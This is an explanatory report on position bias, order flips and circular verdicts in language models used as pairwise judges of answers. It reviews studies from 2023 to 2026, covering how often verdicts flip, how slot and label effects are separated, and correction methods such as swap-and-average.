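# Position bias and circular verdicts in language models used as pairwise judges

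## How a language model compares two answers, and what counts as an inconsistent verdict

A pairwise judge is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that developers use to decide which of two answers to the same question is better. A developer gives the model the question and both answers, and the model replies with its choice. That reply, for one pair of answers shown in one order, is the judge's verdict. Developers collect thousands of verdicts, mostly to rank AI systems and to produce training data for new ones.

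In 2023, researchers found that some verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Later work found circular verdicts, in which answer A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A judge that simply recognised the better answer would produce neither inconsistency, and people disagree about what to conclude. Much of the disagreement depends on the judge's exact input and the replies it may give.

### Why developers turned to models as judges

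A program that marks multiple-choice tests is much easier to write than one that marks travel posts about Hawaii. Writing such a post is one of the tasks in MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Older automatic measures score a text by its similarity to a reference answer, which a travel post doesn't have. People can mark the posts, but Zheng and colleagues describe human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly".

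In 2023, language models were much cheaper judges than people. For *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had three people compare two chatbots on 80 questions. Each comparison took about three minutes, and the paper put the cost at $30 per person. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did the same job for $2, and ChatGPT did it for ten cents. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported a cost of $6 for a thousand simulated judgments, about a fiftieth of what crowd workers cost.

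The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of university researchers, ran an early and widely copied comparison of their chatbot, Vicuna, with its rivals. They put two chatbots' answers to the same question into a single prompt and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Over 80 questions, Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team described the exercise as "fun and non-scientific".

Zheng and colleagues, including several of the same people, then tested the method against 58 human experts. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result did much to win acceptance for the method, but it excludes ties and every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. When the researchers included both, counting the changed verdicts as ties, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and the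 experts and 63% among the experts.

Developers use comparisons between pairs of answers to train models as well as to rank chatbots. They originally paid people to choose between the answers used for training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) replaces those people with a language model, so the judge's biases can affect the data used to train the next model.

A developer could instead have the judge score each answer alone, which the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls the point-wise format, as opposed to the pair-wise one. The number of pairs grows quickly (ten systems make 45 pairs, twenty make 190), but separate scores may miss small differences between two good answers. The order effects discussed here arise only in the pairwise format, where two answers compete for the same verdict.

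### What the judge reads

The standard MT-Bench prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two AI assistants and to consider factors including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation, then give one of three codes: A if assistant A is better, B if assistant B is better, or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", appear below these instructions.

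With the Vicuna prompt, which Wang and colleagues reused, the judge scores each assistant from 1 to 10, and the assistant with the higher score wins. The judge gives the scores before its explanation, so the explanation cannot inform them.

Other researchers use a forced choice, in which the judge may reply only "A" or "B". This prevents ties, which makes rankings easier to compile, but the judge must choose even when it has no grounds for preferring either answer.

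The MT-Bench and Vicuna prompts both explicitly instruct the judge not to let the order of the answers affect the result, but both groups still reported order effects.

### One pair in two orders

Zheng and colleagues print a full example in which GPT-4 compares two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. The answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna, are lists of similar length and quality. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed, citing its advice on dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 judged Vicuna's more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation reads well by itself, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

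If a judge comparing answers X and Y may declare a tie, each order of presentation has three possible outcomes. The two orders together have nine, which reduce to the patterns below.

| X first, Y second | Y first, X second | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | X wins | The same answer wins twice |
| Y wins | Y wins | The same answer wins twice |
| X wins | Y wins | The first slot wins twice |
| Y wins | X wins | The second slot wins twice |
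| Tie | Tie | A stable tie |
| Tie | X or Y wins (or the reverse) | A tie in one order only |

When the judge picks the same slot before and after the two answers swap places, a behaviour called position lock in this report, the winning answer changes. This change is an order flip, and the content of the answers has not decided the choice.

A tie in only one order is a milder disagreement than a reversal, and researchers count it differently. The "conflict rate" of Wang and colleagues includes any pair whose result differs between the two orders, so a win that becomes a tie counts as much as a win that becomes a loss. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals separately from cases where a tie appears once. Two papers can therefore give different rates for identical behaviour. Some researchers also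 record a tie themselves whenever the verdicts in the two orders differ, so those ties are actually order flips.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position, so a single flip does not establish it. Models can return different verdicts for the same prompt, and a judge that picked letters at random would flip on about half of all pairs. About half of those flips would favour the first slot and half the second. A clear majority favouring one slot indicates position bias.

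*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) calculates a judge's preference for an answer separately from its preference for a slot. The judge gives a verdict from +2 (a strong win for the answer in slot A) to −2 (a strong win for the answer in slot B), with 0 for a tie. The calculation assumes that the verdict is the sum of *q*, the judge's leaning towards a particular answer, and *b*, its leaning towards slot A. When that answer is in slot A, the verdict is *q* + *b*. Moving it to slot B changes the sign of *q* but not *b*, so the verdict becomes −*q* + *b*. Subtracting the second verdict from the first and halving the result gives *q*, and half their sum gives *b*.

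If a judge returns +2 in the first order and 0 after the swap, the answer's contribution *q* and the slot's contribution *b* are both 1. A judge that returns +2 both times has a *q* of 0, and one that returns +2 and then −2 has a *b* of 0. Gondara and colleagues apply the formula to averages over 500 answers, which is sensible because one pair could produce any of these numbers by chance. The formula assumes that the two contributions add up, so they also use a test without that assumption, in which the judge compares an answer with an exact copy of itself. Any verdict except a tie must then come from the position.

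### The slot and the letter

In most of these studies, "position" means both an answer's place in the order and its label, because the first answer is usually also called "A" or "Assistant A". Swapping the answers changes both at once, so a judge that returns "A" in both orders may be favouring the first place or the label.

*CalibraEval* (2024) sets out the four arrangements that a full test needs. Either answer can come first, and the first answer can be labeled A or B. The ordinary swap uses two of the four. To isolate the effect of the label, a researcher keeps answer X first and changes its label from A to B. To isolate the effect of position, the researcher moves X from first to second and keeps its label as A.

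Zheng and colleagues changed the assistants' names in their prompt and ran the comparison again. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, had favoured the first answer in 75% of cases, but did so in only 11% after the renaming. GPT-4's rate went from 30% to 29%. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, ran the separate tests on a small model that they had first trained to resist the ordinary swap. On JudgeBench, a set of judging tasks, the model made the same choice 79% of the time when only the labels changed and 46% of the time when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set, the figures were 63% and 67%, so changing the labels altered the choice slightly more often than changing the order.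 These figures measure the bias that remained after training and may not apply to an untrained judge, but they make it unlikely that slot and letter contribute to the bias in a fixed proportion.

Neutral labels do not always help either. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters in multiple-choice questions with rare symbols that have no natural order, and the models' bias still changed unpredictably. When a study reports position bias from an ordinary swap, it is safest to interpret the result as the combined effect of position and letter.

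### Three answers and a circle

A flip is the only inconsistency possible with two answers, but verdicts on three answers can also violate transitivity, the condition that if A is preferred to B, and B to C, then A is preferred to C. This happens when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking fits these verdicts, because whichever answer is ranked first has lost to one of the others.

When a judge compares three answers in pairs and picks a winner each time, the three verdicts can come out in eight ways. Six of these are rankings and two are circles, so a judge that picked winners by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time. A reported rate of circular verdicts near 25% therefore reflects little besides randomness, and even a low rate may reflect some.

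Position alone can also produce circular verdicts. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, and it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a circle. If the last pair is shown with A before C instead, the same judge ranks the answers A, B, C, still without considering their content. Transitive verdicts from a single order therefore don't prove that the judge responded to content. Gondara and colleagues had a version of this problem in their tournament, where the answer listed first was always in slot A and one judge chose that slot far more often than chance would predict.

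For this reason, Zarei and colleagues look for circles only among triples in which every pair has the same winner in both orders. A circle can still occur in such a triple, without any randomness or position bias. Suppose a judge weighs accuracy, depth and clarity equally, and picks whichever answer is better on two of the three. If the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on depth, and C, A, B on clarity, then A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and depth, and C beats A on depth and clarity.

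Circles cause problems in practice because many leaderboards compare each system only with a fixed baseline and rank the systems by their share of wins. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that this method assumes transitivity. In the circle above, a leaderboard with B as its baseline ranks A over C, because A beats B and C loses to B, but the judge prefers C when it compares A and C directly. With A as the baseline, the leaderboard ranks C over B, although the judge prefers B when it compares those two directly.

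A subtler failure is soft intransitivity, in which the verdicts form no circle but the win rates do not fit a single scale of quality. Xu and colleagues measure it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning win rates into scores. In this model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 60% of the time still ranks the three answers in a consistent order, but no set of scores fits all three win rates.

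### From verdicts to preferences

Both kinds of inconsistency matter to a developer who wants a reliable leaderboard, and in a different way to anyone who wants to say what a model *prefers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the notion varies between disciplines, but decision theory offers a precise starting point. In decision theory, a set of preferences is complete if, for any two options, one is preferred to the other or the two are valued equally. If the set is also transitive, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues explain in *Utility Engineering* (2025), one can give every option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. For a finite list of answers, this amounts to putting them in one ranking, with ties where needed, which is impossible if the preferences form a circle.

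Completeness is a strong requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in many everyday cases neither have complete preferences nor need them. Someone may value two options equally, which is indifference, or may have no way of comparing them. A forced choice produces a letter in both cases, so the verdict doesn't distinguish between them.

Independence from order is more basic than either condition, because a preference for X over Y should depend only on the two answers. If X wins only when it appears first, the verdicts depend on position, and we can't use them to rank the answers themselves. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* states the usual assumption when it describes the candidates' positions as "supposed to be immaterial".

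Even flawless verdicts would not show that a judge has a preference of its own. The MT-Bench prompt tells the model to judge which assistant answers the user's question better, not which answer it likes. Similarly, a teacher who applies a standard and gives one essay a higher mark than another may well have enjoyed the other essay more. The word "preference" is often used in the literature without this distinction. Xu and colleagues write of judges' "non-transitive preferences" where they have measured verdicts, and Dubois and colleagues use "simulated preference" for a model's guess at what human annotators would choose.

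Mazeika and colleagues instead describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B". This elicits a stated preference, as opposed to a revealed one, which an observer infers from the model's choices during a task. They also warn against confusing a model's own values with a reward model, which developers train on human choices to score answers. Similar caution is needed with a pairwise judge that follows a list of criteria.

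Inconsistent verdicts may result from the evaluation procedure, the model, or both. Three views have developed. The first is that they are errors caused by a faulty procedure, and that a better procedure would fix them. The second is that the model has no stable preferences for any procedure to find. The third is that the model does have preferences but chooses by position when it is indifferent between two answers and has to pick one, so averaging over both orders reveals the preferences.

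## How much the order of the answers changed the verdict

All three views rely on the same kind of experiment, in which researchers show a judge two answers, swap their order, and measure how often the winner changes. Researchers first ran it in 2023, on judges that are now obsolete, and have repeated it on most generations of models since. This flip rate depends heavily on the judge and on how similar the two answers are, so it means little without details of the experiment's design.

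### The experiments of 2023

In May 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 score pairs of answers that Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT had given to the 80 questions of the Vicuna comparison. Each judge scored every pair twice, once with Vicuna's answer first and once with it second. The researchers repeated this with answers from Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, a much weaker chatbot.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
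|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on two questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 66 when it came second. Someone who ran the comparison in only one order would have concluded either that Vicuna was much worse than ChatGPT or that it was clearly better.

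GPT-4 had a weaker bias, towards the first answer. Vicuna's wins fell by 22, from 41 to 19, when its answers were moved from first to second, but GPT-4's verdict changed on 37 questions. Win rates understate the instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out and a loss that becomes a tie doesn't alter the number of wins.

A month later, Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the two answers barely differed. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's replies are). Some of the pairs were so alike that people could not tell which answer was better. The table also gives the full results of their renaming test.

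| Judge | Names | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Standard | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | Changed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Changed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
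| GPT-4 | Changed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The new names more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency, but without the name "Assistant A" it leaned towards the second answer. Its preference for that name had presumably hidden this bias. GPT-3.5 changed less, and GPT-4 hardly changed at all.

The two papers found opposite biases in versions of the same model, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model strongly favoured the second answer. In Zheng and colleagues', it favoured the first in half of all cases and the second in about one in a hundred. The experiments used different prompts and answer pairs, and neither paper's results show which difference reversed the bias. Still, the contrast is a good reason to name the task when describing a model as biased toward the first or second answer.

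### Separating bias from chance

A shift from two wins to 66 is unlikely to be due to chance. In milder cases, a flip may only mean that the judge would have changed its verdict anyway if asked again with the answers in the same order. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to separate position bias from this kind of chance variation. They collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and calculated three scores for each judge.

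Repetition stability is the share of runs that return the most common reply when the judge sees the same prompt several times. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer after the swap. Preference fairness measures the direction of the flips, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for a judge that always picks the second. A score of 0 means the flips are evenly divided or there are none. To calculate it, the researchers multiply the number of flips towards each slot by that slot's share of all flips, subtract one product from the other, and rescale the result.

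| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
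| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The stability scores make the judges look more consistent than they are. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, and a judge that tossed a coin between two options would still average 0.75, because at least two of any three tosses must agree. The rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree is more useful. When three runs split two to one, the prompt's stability score falls from 1 to 2/3, and two of the three pairs of runs disagree. The rate of disagreement is therefore about twice 1 minus the stability score.

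GPT-4 changed about 6% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, compared with 18% when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt but changed 24% of its verdicts after a swap, so chance can't account for those changes. Chance could account for about half of Claude 3 Haiku's changes, since 22% of its verdicts changed on repetition and 43% after a swap. These comparisons are rough because the repetition test used only a sample of the questions.

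Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports more instability. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, each judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for that pair, and on one pair 56% did. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of this variation probably comes from position bias.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) separates bias from chance more cleanly than earlier work because it tested 21 judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness. The judge with the strongest position bias, a small Alibaba model called Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for reliability when it repeated the same comparisons. Many of its verdicts still depended on the order of the answers, so a developer who checks a judge only by rerunning the same comparisons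 would miss this bias.

Shi and colleagues also confirmed that the direction of the bias depends on the task. GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the first answer on DevBench, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose 2023 results were contradictory, was close to neutral on both.

### The gap in quality between the two answers

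The most consistent finding in this literature is that swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict more often when the answers are close in quality. In Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 as a judge, swapping changed 37 verdicts between Vicuna and ChatGPT and four between Vicuna and Alpaca. When they grouped the pairs by the gap between the two scores, the order often changed the verdict at gaps of one point or less and seldom did at gaps of three or more.

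The additive formula of Gondara and colleagues predicts this pattern, because swapping the answers changes the winner only when the slot's contribution, *b*, is larger than the answers' contribution, *q*. A bias of constant size would therefore determine the winner only in close contests.

Shi and colleagues found the same relationship across their judges, but part of it follows from how they calculate the quality gap. They define it as the distance between a chatbot's win rate and 50%, and they count every inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that flipped on every pair would give every chatbot a win rate of 50%, and so a quality gap of zero, even if some chatbots were far better than others. A chatbot can reach a win rate of 90% only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of its pairs. The score gaps in the earlier paper have a similar weakness, since they come from the judge being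 tested.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by controlling how the answers are made. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had every judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models that ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best, to a Llama model with only a billion parameters. In the hard set, all six came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

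| Judge | Verdicts that changed, easy set | Verdicts that changed, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge did worse on the hard set, usually by a factor of two or three. The source of the answers does not seem to explain the difference. When Feng and colleagues rebuilt the hard set with answers from a different model, the rate for the judge they checked barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%. People also found the hard pairs harder, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison, compared with 7.3 for the easier pairs.

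The percentages include some random variation, because the judges ran at their default temperatures. A tie in only one order also counts as a change. To keep people from remembering an earlier choice, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so ordinary disagreement between two people counts as inconsistency. The 33% result for people suggests that many of the hard pairs have no obvious winner, but it doesn't show that people have a position bias of that size.

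The flips can disappear when the two answers are identical. Zheng and colleagues' three judges always called identical answers a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judges did the same in both orders, although the order affected their verdicts when one answer had citations. The difficult pairs are those in which the answers visibly differ but neither is clearly better.

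Among such pairs, similarity poorly predicts which ones will flip. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of the same science articles from *The Guardian*, with length held nearly constant. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs that flipped scored 0.876 and those that did not scored 0.868. This doesn't contradict the quality-gap effect, because the summaries were all near-paraphrases of each other, and two paraphrases can still differ in an important fact.

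### Judges of 2025 and 2026

The most alarming recent figures come from small or ageing models. Feng and colleagues open their paper with a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, in which the flip rate was 76% for Llama 3 8B (a small model from 2024), 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zarei and colleagues found rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in 2025. Their other judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, the latter with its reasoning set to the minimum. All four had to choose between very similar summaries and could not declare a tie, which is close to a worst case.

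Norman and colleagues tested newer and larger judges on more ordinary pairs. Across the 16 judges whose flips they counted, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers and are harder to judge. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. But two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped about 40% less often on JudgeBench. They were also among the most accurate judges on it, so they may have found fewer of its pairs hard to decide.

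The same paper reports how far each judge's share of first-slot wins on MT-Bench was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Size and price explain only some of the differences, since the distance for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.013, much smaller than for the larger GPT-5.4. A small distance does not rule out position bias, because a judge that picked the first slot in both orders on some pairs, and the second slot in both orders on equally many others, would have a distance of zero.

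*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and they could declare a tie. When the order of the replies was swapped, the most consistent judge gave inconsistent answers 24% of the time, and the average was 31%. Opus 4.6, which had almost no net bias on MT-Bench, was therefore inconsistent at least 24% of the time on this task, where the differences between replies were finer.

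The contrast is even sharper for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Norman and colleagues gave it a modest 0.041. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had it compare news summaries and reply with only a single letter. The order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on one.

Zhang and colleagues turn such counts into a bias parameter, *β*, which is positive if the judge favours the answer shown first and negative if it favours the one shown second. In their model, if two answers are equally good, the odds that the judge picks the first are *e* to the power 2*β*.

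| Judge | *β* | Odds of picking the second of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | about 110 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | about 3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | about 5 to 4 |

These three judges received the same summaries and prompt at a temperature of zero, so the differences come from the models. But the position GPT-4o-mini favours also depends on the task. It favoured the first answer in Yagubyan's experiment, where the tasks included writing, coding and mathematics.

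Some recent tests found that order had little effect. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the work of AI coding agents, swapped the sides in two comparisons, one between closely matched agents and one between a strong and a weak one. All five of its measures still pointed the same way. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, the win rate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave answers with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. Both results are totals over many pairs, so individual flips can cancel out, but the totals may matter more to a developer who only needs to know which system is better overall.

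None of these studies tested a model released after the summer of 2026. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of the models that had it, which may have worsened their results. When Feng and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its verdicts became somewhat more consistent. The best current estimate is that swapping the order of the answers changes fewer than one in ten of a strong judge's verdicts when the answers clearly differ, and a quarter or more when they hardly differ.

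### Proposed causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of language models, and left both ideas for others to test. Their renaming experiment suggested that the labels on the answers were another source.

Position bias may stem from causal attention, a design in which a model processes each word using only the words before it. The judge can therefore read the second answer in light of the first, but not the reverse. Zarei and colleagues cite research in which causal attention favoured earlier positions. Shi and colleagues cite attempts to eliminate the bias by changing the attention mechanism or the way a model encodes position, and describe them as effective. If so, the bias depends on these mechanisms in at least some models.

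Causal attention does not explain the direction of the bias, because the judges in these studies share the left-to-right design, yet some favour the first answer and others the second. Zarei and colleagues reversed the preference of three of their four judges by moving the article. When it came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was placed first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was placed second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. This pattern did not hold for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the prompt put the article first and the model overwhelmingly chose the summary further from it.

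The best evidence that training matters comes from Feng and colleagues, who compared several specialised judges with the general models they were trained from. Training a Qwen model into the judge M-Prometheus-7B cut the share of verdicts it changed on the hard set from 82% to 53%. Training a smaller Qwen model into JudgeLRM-3B raised that share from 69% to 76%. The architecture stayed the same, so the training must have made the difference. The experiment doesn't show what in a model's original training data causes a bias. Shi and colleagues found that judges from the same company tend to agree with one another, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because such models may share a design as well as data.

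The evidence is most direct for labels, though it applies only to some judges. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments on multiple-choice exams by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, a different group from the MT-Bench team. Moving the letters to different positions did little to change how unevenly the models chose among the options. Removing the letters cut a measure of that unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B, a small open model. The models also favoured different letters, with LLaMA-30B choosing A most often and GPT-3.5 choosing C.

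Results are more mixed for judges comparing two essays than for models answering exam questions with four options. Changing the names in the prompt changed Claude-v1's bias but not GPT-4's, and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found no fixed ratio between the effects of an answer's position and its letter.

These proposals concern why a judge favors one position. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge may fall back on position to decide the verdict when it has to choose and finds little else to separate the answers.

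## The view that these are errors of an evaluation procedure

A developer who wants a leaderboard needs to know how often a judge's verdicts match the ones people would give, and whether a better procedure would improve the match. Why the judge falls back on position hardly matters for this purpose. Zheng and colleagues, who made language models popular as judges, described the job in these terms. They treat human evaluation as the gold standard and GPT-4 as "a surrogate for humans". They expected GPT-4 to do well because developers had often trained such models on human choices.

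On this view, the judge is an instrument for measuring human opinion, and an order flip is a measurement error. A pair of scales with one arm slightly longer than the other has a similar bias towards one pan. A careful user corrects for it by weighing the object in each pan in turn and averaging the readings. An order flip is likewise a reason to correct the procedure, and is not evidence of what the model wants.

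### Agreement with people as the test

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a human expert, vote the same way on a randomly chosen question. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time on pairs where both judges named a winner, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Random votes would agree half the time. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots being compared were similar in strength and close to 100% when one was much stronger.

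The paper explains that the comparison with people makes GPT-4 look slightly better than it is. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is a third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat the human figure by voting with the majority. The paper's upper limit for GPT-4 is how often the majority of experts agrees with an individual expert. On the opening questions that was 90%, and GPT-4 reached 85%.

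When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. This is encouraging for the use of GPT-4 as a judge, but it is harder to check GPT-4 against expert votes if its explanations can change those votes.

GPT-4 also passed a test in which it scored each answer alone, so order played no part. The researchers compared the scores to pick a winner. When both this method and pairwise judging produced a winner, it was the same answer 97% of the time. Zheng and colleagues infer that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric". But the 97% excludes ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and including them lowers it to 70%. The higher figure therefore supports the inference only for pairs on which GPT-4 was already consistent.

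### Correcting the order

Zheng and colleagues used the tie rule in their main experiments and called it the conservative option. The rule can produce good verdicts even from a biased judge. Claude had chosen the first slot on three quarters of their hardest pairs. The researchers then applied the rule to about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. When Claude and the visitor both named a winner, they agreed 84% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4. However, the rule left fewer usable verdicts, 1,475 for Claude and 1,944 for GPT-4.

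Soumik (2026), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, tried the rule on five newer judges. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the rule raised their agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, it lowered the agreement of all five by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

The fall on LLMBar is almost guaranteed because every pair has a winner. A tie is always wrong there, so the tie rule can lose correct verdicts but can't gain any. On MT-Bench, people sometimes call a tie, and a tie produced by an order flip may happen to match theirs. A developer should know whether the task has real ties before adopting the rule.

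Zheng and colleagues' other option is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Over many pairs, each chatbot then gets the favoured slot about as often as its rival, so the advantage roughly cancels. This needs no extra calls to the judge. But each verdict remains as unreliable as before, so random order helps a leaderboard more than it helps training data built from individual verdicts.

Swap-and-average is possible when the judge gives scores. Wang and colleagues had the judge score both answers in both orders and gave the win to the answer with the higher mean. They also moved the explanation in the Vicuna prompt ahead of the scores, so that the model could use it when scoring, and averaged the scores from several replies.

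The table shows how often each version's result (win, tie or loss) matched the majority of three human annotators on the 80 Vicuna questions.

| Procedure | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one reply | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one reply | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three replies | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six replies in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three replies in each order | 62.5% | 58.8% |
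| Average human annotator | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The whole package added 9.8 points for GPT-4 and 14.4 for ChatGPT. Extra replies help by themselves, so only a comparison of the two versions with six replies isolates the effect of swapping. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for ChatGPT, about a sixth and a fifth of the total gains. On 80 questions, that is one or two more correct results for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT. The versions without swapping already used a random order, so swap-and-average adds only these small gains to randomisation. Putting the explanation first did more, especially for ChatGPT, which gained 8.2 points from that change alone.

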